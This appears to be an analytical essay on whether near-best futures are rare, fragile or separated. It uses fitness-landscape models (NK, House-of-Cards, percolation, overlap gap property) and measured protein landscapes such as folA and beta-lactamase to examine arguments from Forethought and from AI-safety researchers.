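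### Whether value runs out

The largest disagreement about the scale is over how much a future's size matters. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, according to Forethought. If value is linear in resources, twice as many equally good lives are twice as good. A utopia confined to our solar system would then have only about 10^−22 of the achievable value, assuming the other systems could support similar utopias. On this view, a near-best future has to use most of the reachable resources well.

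If value has an upper bound, much less may be enough. Forethought writes such a view as:

V = f(total wellbeing)

where f always rises but levels off, as the function tanh does. Suppose, for illustration, that V = tanh(s), where s is the number of star systems that each contain a full common-sense utopia. One system gives 76% of the maximum and two give 96%. All the others together can add only the last 4%, so among futures with no serious harms, almost any that reaches the stars is near-best.

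In the discussion of Moorhouse and MacAskill's series, a view is "fussy" if it puts near-best futures in a very narrow region, and "easygoing" if it does not. Bounded views are the main way to be easygoing, but they have difficulties. The bound has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that we are not close to it already. A bounded view also makes the value of our actions depend on how much good exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and any alien civilisations, which Forethought finds absurd. If a great deal of value already exists elsewhere, anything we add moves us only a short way along the curve, and over that distance the curve is almost straight. Bounded and linear views then lead to much the same advice about gains, and near-best futures are rare again if we score futures by what we add.

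A future that is far from the best may still be very good. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session about the series, Moorhouse warned that measuring futures as a fraction of the best can make a very low-scoring future sound hollow or neutral, when it might be far better than the present world. Someone who wants a future much better than today's has less reason to worry about rarity than someone who wants the best one.

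### Futures worse than nothing

The product model cannot represent futures of negative value, since a product of positive factors is always positive. This is a serious omission, because a civilisation that spread suffering animals across other planets or mistreated vast numbers of digital minds could be worse than no civilisation at all.

Letting the factors go negative does not solve the problem, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. If five factors ranged from −1 to 1, a future disastrous in two respects could count as excellent. Of the futures with at least half the best value, 15 out of 16 would have two or four negative factors.

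A more sensible fix is to subtract the harms separately. Suppose that a future's value is the product of five independent factors minus a harm equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The share of futures that reach half the best value falls from one in 1,330 to one in 19,000. The larger change is that 97% of futures now have negative value, because the product averages only 1/32 and the harm averages 1/2. That figure depends entirely on the assumed size of the harms. But subtracting harms makes good futures rarer, if anything, and it means that a typical future may have negative value rather than just low value.

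Moorhouse replied in the thread that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring. This is a reasonable defence of an argument about how to make good futures better, but it is less adequate if someone uses the model to decide whether humanity should become more powerful, since power can increase harms as well as benefits.

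Harms are a particular problem for bounded views. Forethought argues that there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be, because a hellish future with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If goodness nearly reaches its limit at one solar system but badness keeps growing across 10^22 of them, then a probability of the worst future only slightly above one in 10^22 is enough to make humanity's survival bad in expectation, even on a view where most surviving civilisations are near-best.

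### Possible futures and likely ones

Knowing the exact share of possible futures that are near-best would not give us the probability of getting one. Forethought points out that almost all ways of arranging matter fail to make a working car, but this doesn't mean General Motors is unlikely to make one, because engineers do not arrange matter at random.

The protein experiment shows how far selection can separate the two numbers. Working proteins made up about one in 10^11 of the random chains. After eight rounds of keeping and copying the chains that bound ATP, 6.2% of the library bound it. After the experimenters introduced mutations and selected again, 34% did, although the share of possible chains that work had not changed. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, go further and propose as a law of nature that functional information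 increases in any system subject to selection for a function.

Deliberately aiming for a good future can have a similar effect. In the landscape with 20 features and one right setting for each, only one future in 5,000 has at least 18 right. If a society had an independent 90% chance of getting each feature right, it would have a 68% chance of reaching such a future.

But the more factors there are, the more accurate the aim has to be. If value is a product of equal factors, reaching half the best value requires each factor to be at least 87% of its maximum when there are five, 93% when there are ten and 99.3% when there are a hundred. A society that does well on every factor could still fall below half the best value if there are enough of them.

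Someone also has to aim for the right target. Car makers want working cars and can tell when they have one, but people with power over the future may want something other than the best future, or be wrong about what it is. If they pursue the wrong target efficiently, near-best futures could be even less likely than their share of possible futures suggests. Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that good futures are rare is about likely futures, so it depends on what people will want and how well they can achieve it, as well as on how value combines.

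## Fragility: how fast value falls when a good future is changed

How hard it is for a society to keep a near-best future depends on how much value is lost when something about that future changes but the standard for judging it stays the same. In the eight-future example, the best future, 111, is worth 100. Single changes to it lead to futures worth 65, 45 and 55, so one random change cuts its value to 55 on average. That is slightly worse than the average of all eight futures, 57.5. One random change to the lower peak, 000, cuts its value by less, from 60 to 45 on average.

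Averages can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose a future has 20 features and one of them, such as whether anyone is conscious, is worth all 100 points. Changing a random feature then lowers the value by 5 points on average. The average loss is the same if each feature is worth 5 points, but in the first case one change in 20 removes all the value.

### How much value survives several changes

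Suppose we take a future in the NK model and change d of its N features at random. A feature's contribution stays the same if neither that feature nor any of its K partners is among the d. Otherwise, a new random number replaces it. There are C(N, d) ways to choose d features from N, and C(N − K − 1, d) of them avoid the features that affect a given contribution. The expected share of untouched contributions is therefore:

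ρ(d) = C(N − K − 1, d) / C(N, d)

The old and new futures share only the untouched contributions, so ρ(d) is also the correlation between their values across all the landscapes the model can generate. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* gives an equivalent formula, and Campos, Adami and Wilke use the same reasoning about untouched contributions in *Optimal adaptive performance and delocalization in NK fitness landscapes*. The table shows the correlation for 20 features.

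| K | 1 change | 2 changes | 5 changes | Correlation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If K = 4, one change does as much damage to the correlation as five changes do if K = 0.

The last column condenses each row into one number. Weinberger introduced the correlation length to measure ruggedness along a random walk, in which each step changes one random feature. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) defines it as:

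τ = −1 / ln ρ(1)

If the correlation shrank by the same proportion at every step, it would fall to about 37% after τ steps. A longer correlation length means a smoother landscape.

The correlation applies to a future's height above the average, not its total value. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and a change is expected to leave 75% of its height above the average. If the average future is worth 50, the expected value after the change is 87.5. If the average future is worth nothing, the expected value is 75. So the same landscape looks more fragile to someone who thinks the average future is worthless.

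Fragility is also distinct from the number of peaks. *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013) points out that the number of peaks depends on which features interact with which, but the correlation doesn't. Fragility can even fall as the number of peaks rises. If features interact in separate groups of five, increasing N from 20 to 200 raises the expected number of peaks from 809 to about 10^29. But a single change then affects only one contribution in 40, so it matters less, and the correlation after one change rises from 0.75 to 0.975.

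### When the starting point is a peak

The table applies when we know nothing about the neighbours of the future we start from. A random change to an ordinary future is about as likely to help as to harm, but at a peak every change does harm, so the expected loss is larger than the correlation implies.

We can calculate the difference for separate groups of K + 1 features. At a peak, each group's value is the highest of K + 2 random values, its own and those of its K + 1 neighbours. The neighbours' values exclude the highest, so on average they are lower than a fresh random draw. After one change, an average peak therefore keeps a share 1 − (K + 2)/N of its height, instead of the 1 − (K + 1)/N it would keep if the change gave the group a fresh random value. With 20 features and K = 4, it keeps 70% instead of 75%.

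The global peak keeps 74% of its value. Each of its groups is the best of 32 combinations, and we learn little about how bad a particular neighbour is from knowing that it is worse than the best of 32. But the global peak starts higher, so it loses more in absolute terms. It falls from 0.93 to 0.69 on the earlier scale of peak heights, while an average peak falls from 0.57 to 0.40.

*2-bit Flip Mutation Elementary Fitness Landscapes* (Langdon, 2010) describes a class of landscapes in which the average value of a point's neighbours always lies a fixed fraction of the way from the point's own value to the overall average, whether or not the point is a peak. Landscapes without interaction between features belong to this class, and with 20 features the fraction is a tenth. The eight-future example is not in this class, since the neighbours of 000 average 45 even though 000 is above the overall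 average. To know how fragile a particular good future is, we would have to examine its neighbours.

### Curvature around a smooth optimum

Some features, such as the power of a police force, vary by degrees. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, sketched how to analyse fragility in such cases. Near the best future x*, a smooth value function is approximately:

V(x* + δ) ≈ V(x*) + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of V at x*. Its eigenvectors are directions of change, and the size of each eigenvalue measures how sharply value curves downwards in that direction. A change of size s in a direction with curvature c lowers value by about ½cs², so value is fragile in directions with high curvature, while changes in directions with almost no curvature hardly matter.

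These directions need not match the features we would naturally list. Let p and q be how far the powers of the police and the courts are above their ideal levels, and suppose, for illustration, that

V = 100 − 20(p − q)² − 0.5(p + q)²

Giving the police one extra unit of power lowers the value by 20.5 points. Giving both the police and the courts one extra unit lowers it by only 2 points, although the change is larger. The curvature is 80 in the direction that upsets the balance between them and 2 in the direction that preserves it. Wentworth concluded that if circumstances allow change only in the flat directions, every reachable future near the best one is almost as good. He also warned that this simple model has many problems.

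Wentworth's sketch treats the optimum as smooth, which makes small errors look almost harmless. Near a smooth optimum, halving an error divides the loss by four, so small enough changes do little damage. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* contrasts smooth random functions, where the correlation between the values at two points falls with the square of the distance between them, with jagged ones, where it falls in proportion to the distance. In the NK model it falls in proportion to the distance at first, even if K = 0, partly because a feature with two settings cannot change by half. The sketch is therefore a better guide to features that vary by degree, such as the balance between police and courts, than to all-or-nothing features, such as whether a future contains any conscious beings.

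### Sharp peaks and plateaus

The extreme case of fragility in biology is a sharp peak, where one genotype has high fitness and all others have the same lower fitness. A population can stay on such a peak only if the fittest genotype's advantage makes up for the offspring it loses to mutation. According to *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, a genotype that reproduces W times as fast as the rest persists if the average number of mutations per genome is below ln W. For a fourfold advantage, the limit is about 1.4 mutations. At a fixed error rate per gene, the advantage needed grows exponentially with the number of genes.

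A broad, lower peak can therefore be better than a sharp, high one. If a landscape has both, a population shifts abruptly to the lower peak once the mutation rate is high enough. Campos and colleagues saw something similar in simulated populations with N = 32 and K = 8. The populations found the highest peaks at a mutation rate of about 0.5% per gene. At 1% they left the peak they had occupied and settled on several nearby ones, which the researchers thought were probably flatter.

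The same trade-off applies to futures. Suppose one future is worth 100 but any slip reduces its value to zero, while another is worth 80 whatever slips occur. With 20 features and an independent 1% chance of a slip in each, the first has an expected value of 82. With a 2% chance, its expected value is 67, so the less ambitious future is better.

In biology, Srivastava and colleagues define the robustness of a genotype as the fraction of its neighbours that produce the same organism or trait. The robustness of a near-best future can likewise be defined as the fraction of its neighbours, the futures that differ from it in one feature, that are also near-best. This fraction can vary widely within one landscape. Suppose each of 20 features adds 5 points when right, and a near-best future must be worth more than 85. The best future has a robustness of 100%, because changing any one feature leaves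 it worth 95. A future with 18 features right is worth 90, so it is near-best, but its robustness is only 10%. Changing any of those 18 lowers its value to 85, which is not enough, so only the two neighbours that correct a wrong feature are near-best.

The correlation alone does not show whether a landscape has plateaus or slopes. *Percolation on fitness landscapes* examines a version of the NK model in which every contribution is either 0 or 1, so many neighbours have equal value. The correlation formula stays the same, but if each change replaces five contributions, as it can when K = 4, about a quarter of single changes to a random future leave its value unchanged.

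A future on a plateau can still be fragile, because most of a high-dimensional plateau is close to its edge. Suppose that futures have 20 features and that every future within four changes of an ideal one is equally good. The plateau contains 6,196 futures, and 78% of them are exactly four changes from the ideal. From any of these, 16 of the 20 possible changes lead off the plateau. The average robustness across the plateau is only 37%.

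Populations do better than this average. *Graph-based representations in modern protein science* (Matthews, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) explains that populations tend to move towards the densely connected interior of a plateau, where more mutations are harmless. Lineages near the edge lose more of their descendants, so those further in gradually make up more of the population. This produces mutational robustness, and proteins end up more stable than they need to be. If every genotype off the illustrative plateau died, the average robustness of a large population would settle at about 60%, although half of its members would still be at the edge.

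A single civilisation gets no such help, because it has no copies to replace it if it fails. If it has no way to tell where the edge is, random drift will probably take it there. It would have to build in a safety margin deliberately, for example by storing more food or keeping more independent courts than it needs in a normal year.

### Which changes count as small

Yudkowsky's examples of fragility remove something completely, such as boredom or consciousness. Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, questioned how far such examples generalise in a blog post called *But exactly how complex and fragile?* She doubted that even a small gap between what we describe and what is good would cost us everything. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, later compared values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but we can infer little from this about the small errors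 that a system makes after learning from many pictures of faces. Grace was discussing errors in the values of AI systems, but the same problem arises with changes to the future, because removing a feature completely doesn't show how much value would be lost by altering it slightly.

In a reply to the post, Wentworth said that "distance" has no fixed meaning here. Two possibilities that seem close to a person may be far apart in an AI system's representation of the world, and vice versa. Value might be robust under human ideas of similarity but fragile under many mathematically simple measures of distance, so he wanted to ask under which measures value is fragile.

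Suppose there are ten kinds of plug and ten kinds of socket, and each can follow either of two standards. A future is worth 100 if every plug fits its socket and nothing otherwise. If one step changes a single plug or socket, every good future is as fragile as possible, because all 20 steps from it lead to a future worth nothing. But if a standards body always changes a plug and its socket together, and that counts as one step, all ten steps from a good future lead to another good future. Its robustness rises from zero to 100%, although no future's value has changed. In his work on search algorithms, Terry Jones described this dependence on the choice of step as "one operator, one landscape", where an operator is a way of moving from one candidate to another.

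Circumstances determine which kind of step is relevant, so fragility isn't a matter of taste. The first kind is relevant if manufacturers can change plugs without consulting anyone, and the second if the law prevents this.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in a review of the discussion that fragility depends on more than distance. He defined fragility as how sensitive the final outcome is to certain disturbances, given a starting state and the dynamics that follow. Two people might agree about distance but disagree about fragility because one expects a single powerful AI system to pursue a flawed goal to the end, while the other expects many systems whose mistakes people keep correcting.

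Wentworth answered that leaving the dynamics out was an advantage. If we work out once which sets of changes value can withstand, we can reuse the answer in many scenarios and need only a measure of distance for each one. In a world run by competing companies, for instance, two outcomes might count as close if they are equally profitable. Turner asked whether this brought the dynamics back in, since something has to generate the changes. Wentworth replied that we need to know which changes occur, but not how they arise. They nearly agreed on a version in which the dynamics determine which states of the world are reachable, and we then examine the value function over those states.

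The eight-future example shows that the lasting harm from a slip depends on how the society changes afterward. Suppose it repeatedly makes whichever single change helps most. If it loses one of the three reforms at 111, its best change is to restore that reform, so the loss is temporary. But if it loses both inspections and the joint force while staying disarmed, it is at 100, which is worth 40. Restoring inspections would raise the value to 55, restoring the joint force to 45, and rearming to 60. The society therefore rearms and stays at 000, where no single reform helps. If it had lost either of the other two pairs of reforms, it would have returned to 111.

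We could fit this into Wentworth's approach by treating the slip and all the attempted repairs as one change, from 111 to 000. But to know that this change belongs on the list, we have to work out how the society would respond to the slip.

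## Separation: how far apart the best futures lie and whether paths join them

How hard it is to move between two good futures depends on the distance between them and on depth, which is how far value has to fall on the best route. A route changes one feature at a time, and the best route is the one whose lowest point is highest. We can call the value at that lowest point the pass, as on a mountain map:

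pass(x, y) = the maximum, over all routes from x to y, of the lowest value on the route

In the eight-future example, the peaks 000 and 111 are three changes apart. The best route between them goes through 001 (50) and 011 (65), so the pass is 50. A society going from 000 to 111 loses 10 points on the way, but one going back loses 50 before it recovers to 60.

Two near-best futures are in the same cluster if a route of near-best futures joins them, which happens when the pass between them is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 49 makes 001 near-best, which joins the isolated future 000 to the rest.

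The distance between two peaks doesn't determine how much value a society must lose to move between them. In the landscape that rewards an even number of 1s, the closest perfect futures are only two changes apart, but every future between them is worth nothing. In the landscape that gives 5 points for each of 20 features that has the more common setting, the two peaks are 20 changes apart, but the best path between them falls only to 50 points. A society that can make two changes at once can cross the first gap without loss, but it would still lose almost as much crossing the second.

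### Random values and clustered peaks

On a House-of-Cards landscape, a future's value is unrelated to where it is, so the two best futures are like two strings chosen at random. They have an even chance of differing on each feature. With 20 features, they differ on 10 on average, and on between 7 and 13 about 88% of the time. With 1,000 features, they almost always differ on between 450 and 550.

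Two futures chosen at random from the 1,000 best in a 20-feature House-of-Cards landscape typically differ on about ten features. A future's nearest neighbor among the 1,000 is usually closer, with a 72% chance of being within three changes.

High peaks are much closer together in the NK model when K is small. Kauffman and Weinberger reported that at K = 2 the highest peaks are nearest to one another and also have the largest basins. They said such a landscape has a "Massif Central", after the highlands of southern France. As K increases, this clustering disappears quickly and the difference in basin size disappears more slowly.

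Kauffman's test used 96 features and K = 2, 4 and 8. Such a landscape has about 8 × 10^28 futures, too many to list, so he found peaks by random uphill walks and plotted their heights against their distance from the highest one he found. *Rugged Fitness Landscapes of Kauffman Model with a Scale-Free Network* repeats the test with 256 features and also finds that, at K = 2, peaks are lower the further they are from the highest one.

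A simple example, worked out here, shows why. Suppose 20 features form ten pairs and interact only within their pair. A pair has two peaks if its two best combinations are opposites, which happens a third of the time. If three of the ten pairs have two peaks, the landscape has eight peaks. They all agree on the other 14 features, so none is more than six changes from the global peak. Each pair in its second-best combination moves a peak two changes further from the global peak and lowers its value, so higher peaks tend to be closer to the global peak. With larger groups, the peaks have fewer settings in common, and when all the features form one group, the landscape is House-of-Cards.

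Kauffman's sample of peaks could have been biased, because he found them by uphill walks, which reach peaks with large basins more often. Østman, Hintze and Adami avoided this in *Critical properties of complex fitness landscapes* (2010) by listing every peak on landscapes with 20 features. They used a version of the NK model that multiplies the contributions instead of adding them. At K = 2 there were 98 peaks on average, and they were closer together than random points. At K = 4 there were 720, spread almost as evenly as random points, but the highest 95 or so were clustered. So if a society on such a landscape has reached a high peak, a better one is more likely to be nearby than far away.

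Østman and colleagues also linked every pair of peaks that were two changes apart. As they included lower peaks, the small groups suddenly merged into large ones that extended across the whole landscape. The more rugged landscapes always had two of these large groups, never closer than three changes. They left the explanation to the reader, but it follows from counting 1s. Two changes cannot turn an even number of 1s into an odd number, so peaks with an even number never link to peaks with an odd number. The two kinds are always an odd number of changes apart, and that number must be at least three because neighbours cannot both be peaks.

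A population following these links between peaks has to pass through a worse genotype each time it moves from one peak to the next, and some of the peaks on the way are low, so the links do not represent paths that stay among near-best futures.

### Many good states with little in common

Physicists study similar landscapes to understand spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, every pair of features has a random weight, positive or negative. A future gains the weight if the two features have the same setting and loses it if they differ:

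F(s) = Σ gᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the setting of feature i, either 1 or −1, and gᵢⱼ is the weight for features i and j. Chatterjee (2009, *Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses*) proved that when N is large, this landscape almost certainly has many states that are close to the maximum value but differ from one another on about half their features. As N grows, the number of such states grows without limit and their values get closer to the maximum.

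Chatterjee contrasts this with a landscape in which each feature has its own random weight and none interact. Any near-best state there must agree with the best one on nearly every feature. But on both landscapes, the values of two randomly chosen states are almost independent, so we cannot learn whether the best futures are alike by comparing randomly chosen ones.

The theorem is useful only when N, the number of features, is extremely large. It guarantees (ln N)^(1/8) such states, each with at least 1 − (ln N)^(−1/8) of the maximum value. To guarantee three states with two-thirds of the maximum, N would have to be about 10^2849. Chatterjee notes that better constants may be possible, but the proof gives no useful guarantee for a landscape with a thousand features.

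The theorem shows that some near-best states are far apart, but it doesn't rule out a chain of other near-best states between them. Chatterjee called the result multiple valleys "in a weak sense" because a good state might be isolated instead of belonging to a large region of good states. (Physicists minimise energy, so their valleys are our peaks.)

### When intermediate distances are empty

A landscape has the overlap gap property if any two near-best futures are either very close or very far apart, and at least some pairs are far apart. This property rules out a chain of near-best futures, each one step from the next, that joins a far-apart pair. Our distance from the start changes by one at each step, so any route between the pair must pass through the intermediate distances, where no near-best future exists.

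In the landscape that rewards the more common setting, for example, two near-best futures at the 85% threshold differ on either at most four features or at least 16.

Gamarnik and Sudan introduced the overlap gap property using the problem of finding the largest possible set of unlinked points in a random network. According to *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (2025), they considered sets with about 85% of the maximum size and found that any two overlap either a lot or a little. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, report that later work found a version of the gap in sets just over half the maximum size. The best known algorithms also get stuck at half the maximum, despite decades of effort.

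The gap prevents stable algorithms from finding near-best answers. An algorithm is stable if a small change in the problem produces only a small change in its answer. Suppose a stable algorithm solves one random problem, and we gradually change that problem into an unrelated one. The answer moves in small steps and ends far from where it began, because good answers to unrelated problems have little in common. Along the way, its distance from the first answer must fall in the gap. If the gap also holds between answers to different versions of the problem, then either the first answer or the current one is not near-best. This argument applies to many methods that use only local information or improve a guess by small adjustments.

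The overlap gap property doesn't rule out every efficient method. Li and Schramm proved that finding the shortest path through a random network has this property, although standard algorithms solve the problem easily. The near-shortest paths share almost none of their links. The only exception known before this was a set of algebraic equations that can be solved by elimination, and researchers had mostly dismissed it.

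*Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (Koehler and Shin, 2025) found that the gap still correctly predicts whether local search, which works by small changes, will succeed. It fails when the candidates are individual paths and succeeds when they are whole trees, each containing a path from the start to every other point. The problem is the same in both cases, but changing the candidates changes the landscape.

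Researchers still rely on the overlap gap property. *Large Average Subtensor Problem* (2025) cites more than a dozen papers that use it to derive nearly exact limits on algorithms. But some of the results depend on unproved assumptions. One is the limit for an important class of algorithms on spin glasses whose features interact in groups of four, six or more. According to *The Overlap Gap Property* (2026), this limit requires the gap to extend from two-valued features to continuous ones, which nobody has proved. *Balancing fractional Brownian motion* (2026) proves that another problem has a gap, but not that the gap makes stable algorithms fail. It adds that a problem without a gap is not necessarily easy. *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026) suggests that an algorithm would have to exploit a problem's structure in a fundamentally new way to reach the isolated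 clusters.

Some landscapes also have good regions that we would miss if we studied only typical near-best states. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) describes a conjecture that algorithms succeed when there are rare, dense regions of solutions with unusually large basins. By analogy, most near-best futures could be isolated even though a society could reach a few that are close together.

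If good futures have an overlap gap, a society that revises its plans only slightly as it learns more could have trouble finding them. But the proofs concern random problems with very many features, and nobody has shown that the value of futures behaves this way.

### Ridges of good futures

Gavrilets, the biologist who argued that ridges connect the peaks, called such landscapes "holey" because he treated the bad genotypes as holes and ignored differences in height among the good ones. If the good genotypes form a connected network, a population can travel a long way without crossing a valley.

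Suppose each future has N neighbours and is near-best with probability p, independently of the others. A near-best future then has about Np near-best neighbours. Chains of near-best futures soon end if this number is below 1, but can keep branching and merge into one giant cluster if it is above 1.

Bollobás, Kohayakawa and Łuczak proved the exact version in 1994, as *Supercritical Site Percolation on the Hypercube* (Diskin and Krivelevich, 2022) explains. If p = (1 + ε)/N for a small fixed ε > 0, then with probability approaching 1 as N grows, there is exactly one giant cluster, containing about 2ε · 2^N/N futures. Diskin and Krivelevich proved that every other cluster has at most a constant multiple of N futures. *Supercritical Site Percolation on Regular Graphs* (2026) extends the result to many other networks in which every point has the same number of neighbours.

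Just above the threshold, the giant cluster contains only a minority of the near-best futures. Its share s satisfies s = 1 − e^(−Nps), which gives:

| Average number of near-best neighbours (Np) | Share in the giant cluster |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

This makes the best futures in House-of-Cards landscapes easier to reach from one another than the number of peaks suggests. In the earlier example with 20 features and about 15% of futures near-best, each future has about three near-best neighbours, so around 94% of the near-best futures should be in one cluster, despite the 50,000 peaks. With 1,000 features, the top 0.3% of futures would be connected to the same degree. But if a few futures are vastly better than the rest, even a route that stays within the top 0.3% could lose almost all of the value along the way.

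Connecting every near-best future is much harder. *Percolation on fitness landscapes* explains that this requires more than half of all futures to be near-best, because otherwise some of them have no near-best neighbours. In the example with 20 features, about 6,100 of the 157,000 near-best futures would be isolated.

Good futures can be rare and still connected, but a share of 1/N is not very rare. It is about 10 bits of functional information with 1,000 features, and about 20 with a million. Good futures could easily be rarer than that. In the laboratory estimate, about one random protein in 10^11 had a given activity. A chain of 80 amino acids has only 1,520 neighbours, so if working proteins were scattered at random, nearly all would be isolated. Connections between things that rare have to come from structure in the landscape.

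### How structure changes the threshold

Correlation between neighbours can make a giant cluster easier or harder to form. *Percolation on fitness landscapes* studies a model in which random links join neighbouring genotypes into blocks, and each block is entirely good or entirely bad. If each genotype has half a link on average, the share of good genotypes needed for a giant cluster falls from 1/N to 0.5/N. As the average approaches one link, the required share falls far below 1/N. But with two links it rises to about 2.9/N, because one huge block fills much of the space and is probably bad. These figures come from an informal argument, which is supported by simulations with up to 20 genes.

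Structure matters even more when goodness depends on avoiding bad combinations. Suppose certain pairs of settings are incompatible, as free movement and sealed borders might be, and a future is good if it contains no such pair. If we choose cN incompatible pairs at random, good futures almost certainly exist for large N if c is below 1. They are an exponentially small share of all futures, but the most likely outcome is that they form a single cluster. In the limit of many features, the probability of a single cluster is:

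√((1 − c)eᶜ)

For c = 0.5 this is 91%. With 1,000 features, there would be 500 incompatible pairs, and at most about one future in 10^31 would be good. The good futures can still be connected because many features can change freely without creating a bad combination.

When incompatibilities involve three features at a time, methods from statistical physics suggest that good futures form a single cluster up to about 3.96N incompatible triples, then split into exponentially many clusters, and disappear at about 4.48N. A society could therefore lose the routes between good futures while good futures still exist.

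Good futures connect more easily when features vary by degree. *Percolation on fitness landscapes* also places ideal points at random in a continuous space and counts everything within a small distance of any ideal point as good. With N features, a giant cluster can then form when only about 1/2^N of the space is good, which is less than one part in a trillion for 40 features. This is partly because every ideal point in the model is surrounded by good futures, which amounts to assuming that good futures are not fragile.

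We should also not require every future along a route to have exactly the same value. In the version of the NK model with contributions of 0 or 1, futures of equal value usually form exponentially many separate clusters, even when K = 0, meaning that nothing interacts. A society moving across such a landscape may have to go through small gains and losses, but these are no obstacle if every future on the way is near-best.

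### Rarity, fragility and separation vary independently

If near-best futures are scattered at random, their share p measures their rarity, equals their average robustness, and determines whether they form a giant cluster. Someone who imagines a random landscape will therefore expect rare futures to be fragile and separated too.

With structure, the properties can occur in any combination. The landscapes below are illustrations with 20 features and a threshold of 85%.

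| What makes a future valuable | Share near-best | Loss from one change to a best future | Position of near-best futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points for each right setting | 1 in 5,000 | 5 points | One cluster |
| 5 points for each feature with the more common setting | 1 in 2,500 | 5 points | Two clusters, 16 changes apart |
| 100 points if ten essential features are right | 1 in 1,024 | Everything, for half of all changes | One cluster |
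| 100 points for all zeros or all ones | 1 in 524,288 | Everything | Two futures, 20 changes apart |
| 100 points if one essential feature is right | 1 in 2 | Everything, for one change in 20 | One cluster |
| 100 points for an even number of 1s | 1 in 2 | Everything | All isolated, two changes apart |
| 100 points, or 50 if exactly ten features are 1 | 82% | Usually nothing | Two clusters, two changes apart |

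In the third landscape, a society could move among all 1,024 perfect futures by changing only the ten features that don't matter, but a mistake in any of the other ten would ruin it. In the last landscape, near-best futures are common, and 61% of them lose no value no matter which single feature changes. But they form two clusters, and a society that changes one feature at a time cannot get from one to the other without losing half its value on the way.

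## What measured fitness landscapes show

Biologists have measured real fitness landscapes, and a few are now large enough for us to check whether good variants are rare, fragile or far apart. We can also simulate populations on the largest ones and count how many reach the high peaks.

### How biologists measure a landscape

An experimenter picks a few positions in a gene and makes every combination of changes at those positions. Each variant goes into its own cells, and all the cells grow together in one flask. Cells with a better variant multiply faster, so the experimenter reads the population's DNA before and after growth to see which variants became more common. Suppose a variant rises from one cell in 1,000 to four in 1,000, while the natural version of the gene, called the wild type, rises from one in 100 to two in 100. The variant's share quadrupled and the wild type's doubled, so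 the variant did twice as well.

If a property, such as how tightly a protein sticks to DNA, has little effect on growth, the experimenter can link it to a fluorescent protein and have a machine sort the cells by brightness. The experimenter then reads the DNA in each group to find which variants are strong and which are weak.

A missing variant can hide a route or make a neighbouring variant look like a peak. Researchers therefore need to measure every combination, which keeps the landscapes small. DNA has four letters, so nine positions have 4^9 = 262,144 combinations, and twenty positions have about a trillion.

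### Direct paths between two proteins

In 2006 a team measured all 32 combinations of five mutations in the gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from some antibiotics. Together, the five mutations make the enzyme much more effective. A bacterium could acquire them in 5! = 120 orders, but Srivastava and colleagues report that resistance rises at every step in only 18.

If the mutations did not interact, all 120 orders would work. If the intermediate variants had random values between those of the ancestor and the full mutant, we would expect five orders to work, because the four variants along any path have a 1 in 24 chance of being in rising order. The real enzyme's landscape is between these extremes, as are most landscapes of similar size.

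A later study examined the 15 mutations that separate the original Wuhan coronavirus from the Omicron BA.1 variant in the receptor-binding domain, a part of the spike protein. It measured how tightly nearly all of the 32,768 combinations of these mutations bind to ACE2, the molecule on human cells that the virus attaches to. There are 15! (about 1.3 trillion) direct paths between the two versions, and Krug and Oros report that none of them improves binding at every step.

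The lack of a direct path doesn't show that the landscape is extremely rugged. Every direct path includes all 15 mutations, so a single mutation that weakens binding whenever it appears would block them all. The virus acquired all 15 anyway. It may have taken an indirect route, gone through a period of weaker binding, or gained some other advantage from mutations that weakened binding. The lack of a direct path to one particular future would therefore be weak evidence that good futures in general are out of reach.

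### The folA landscape

*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the largest measured landscapes. The team studied folA, a gene for an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They varied nine DNA letters, which encode three neighbouring amino acids (the building blocks of proteins), and measured the fitness of 99.7% of the 262,144 possible variants in the presence of the drug. Many variants of the enzyme do not work, so a substitute gene kept the bacteria alive while the team built the collection. They switched this gene off for the measurement. Six parallel runs gave very similar results.

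About 7% of the folA variants work, a rarity of 3.9 bits. The other 93% do about as badly as variants with two stop codons, which cut the protein short. Random proteins with a given activity are far rarer, at an estimated 36.5 bits, but the comparison is uneven because the folA variants differ at only three positions in an enzyme that already works.

Very good variants are rarer. The landscape has 514 peaks, and 408 of them are worse than the wild type. Papkou and colleagues class 74 of the peaks as high, with at least 100 times the wild type's resistance to the drug. These 74 are about one variant in 3,500, or 11.8 bits. We cannot use the 85% threshold here without choosing a zero, because the study gives fitness on a logarithmic scale where zero is the wild type's fitness.

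We can also calculate fragility from the study's counts of neighbouring variants. On average, about 18 of a working variant's 27 neighbours also work, a robustness of 66%, so about a third of single changes to a working variant break the enzyme. If the working variants were scattered at random, only about two of the 27 would work, or 7%, the same as the share of all variants that work.

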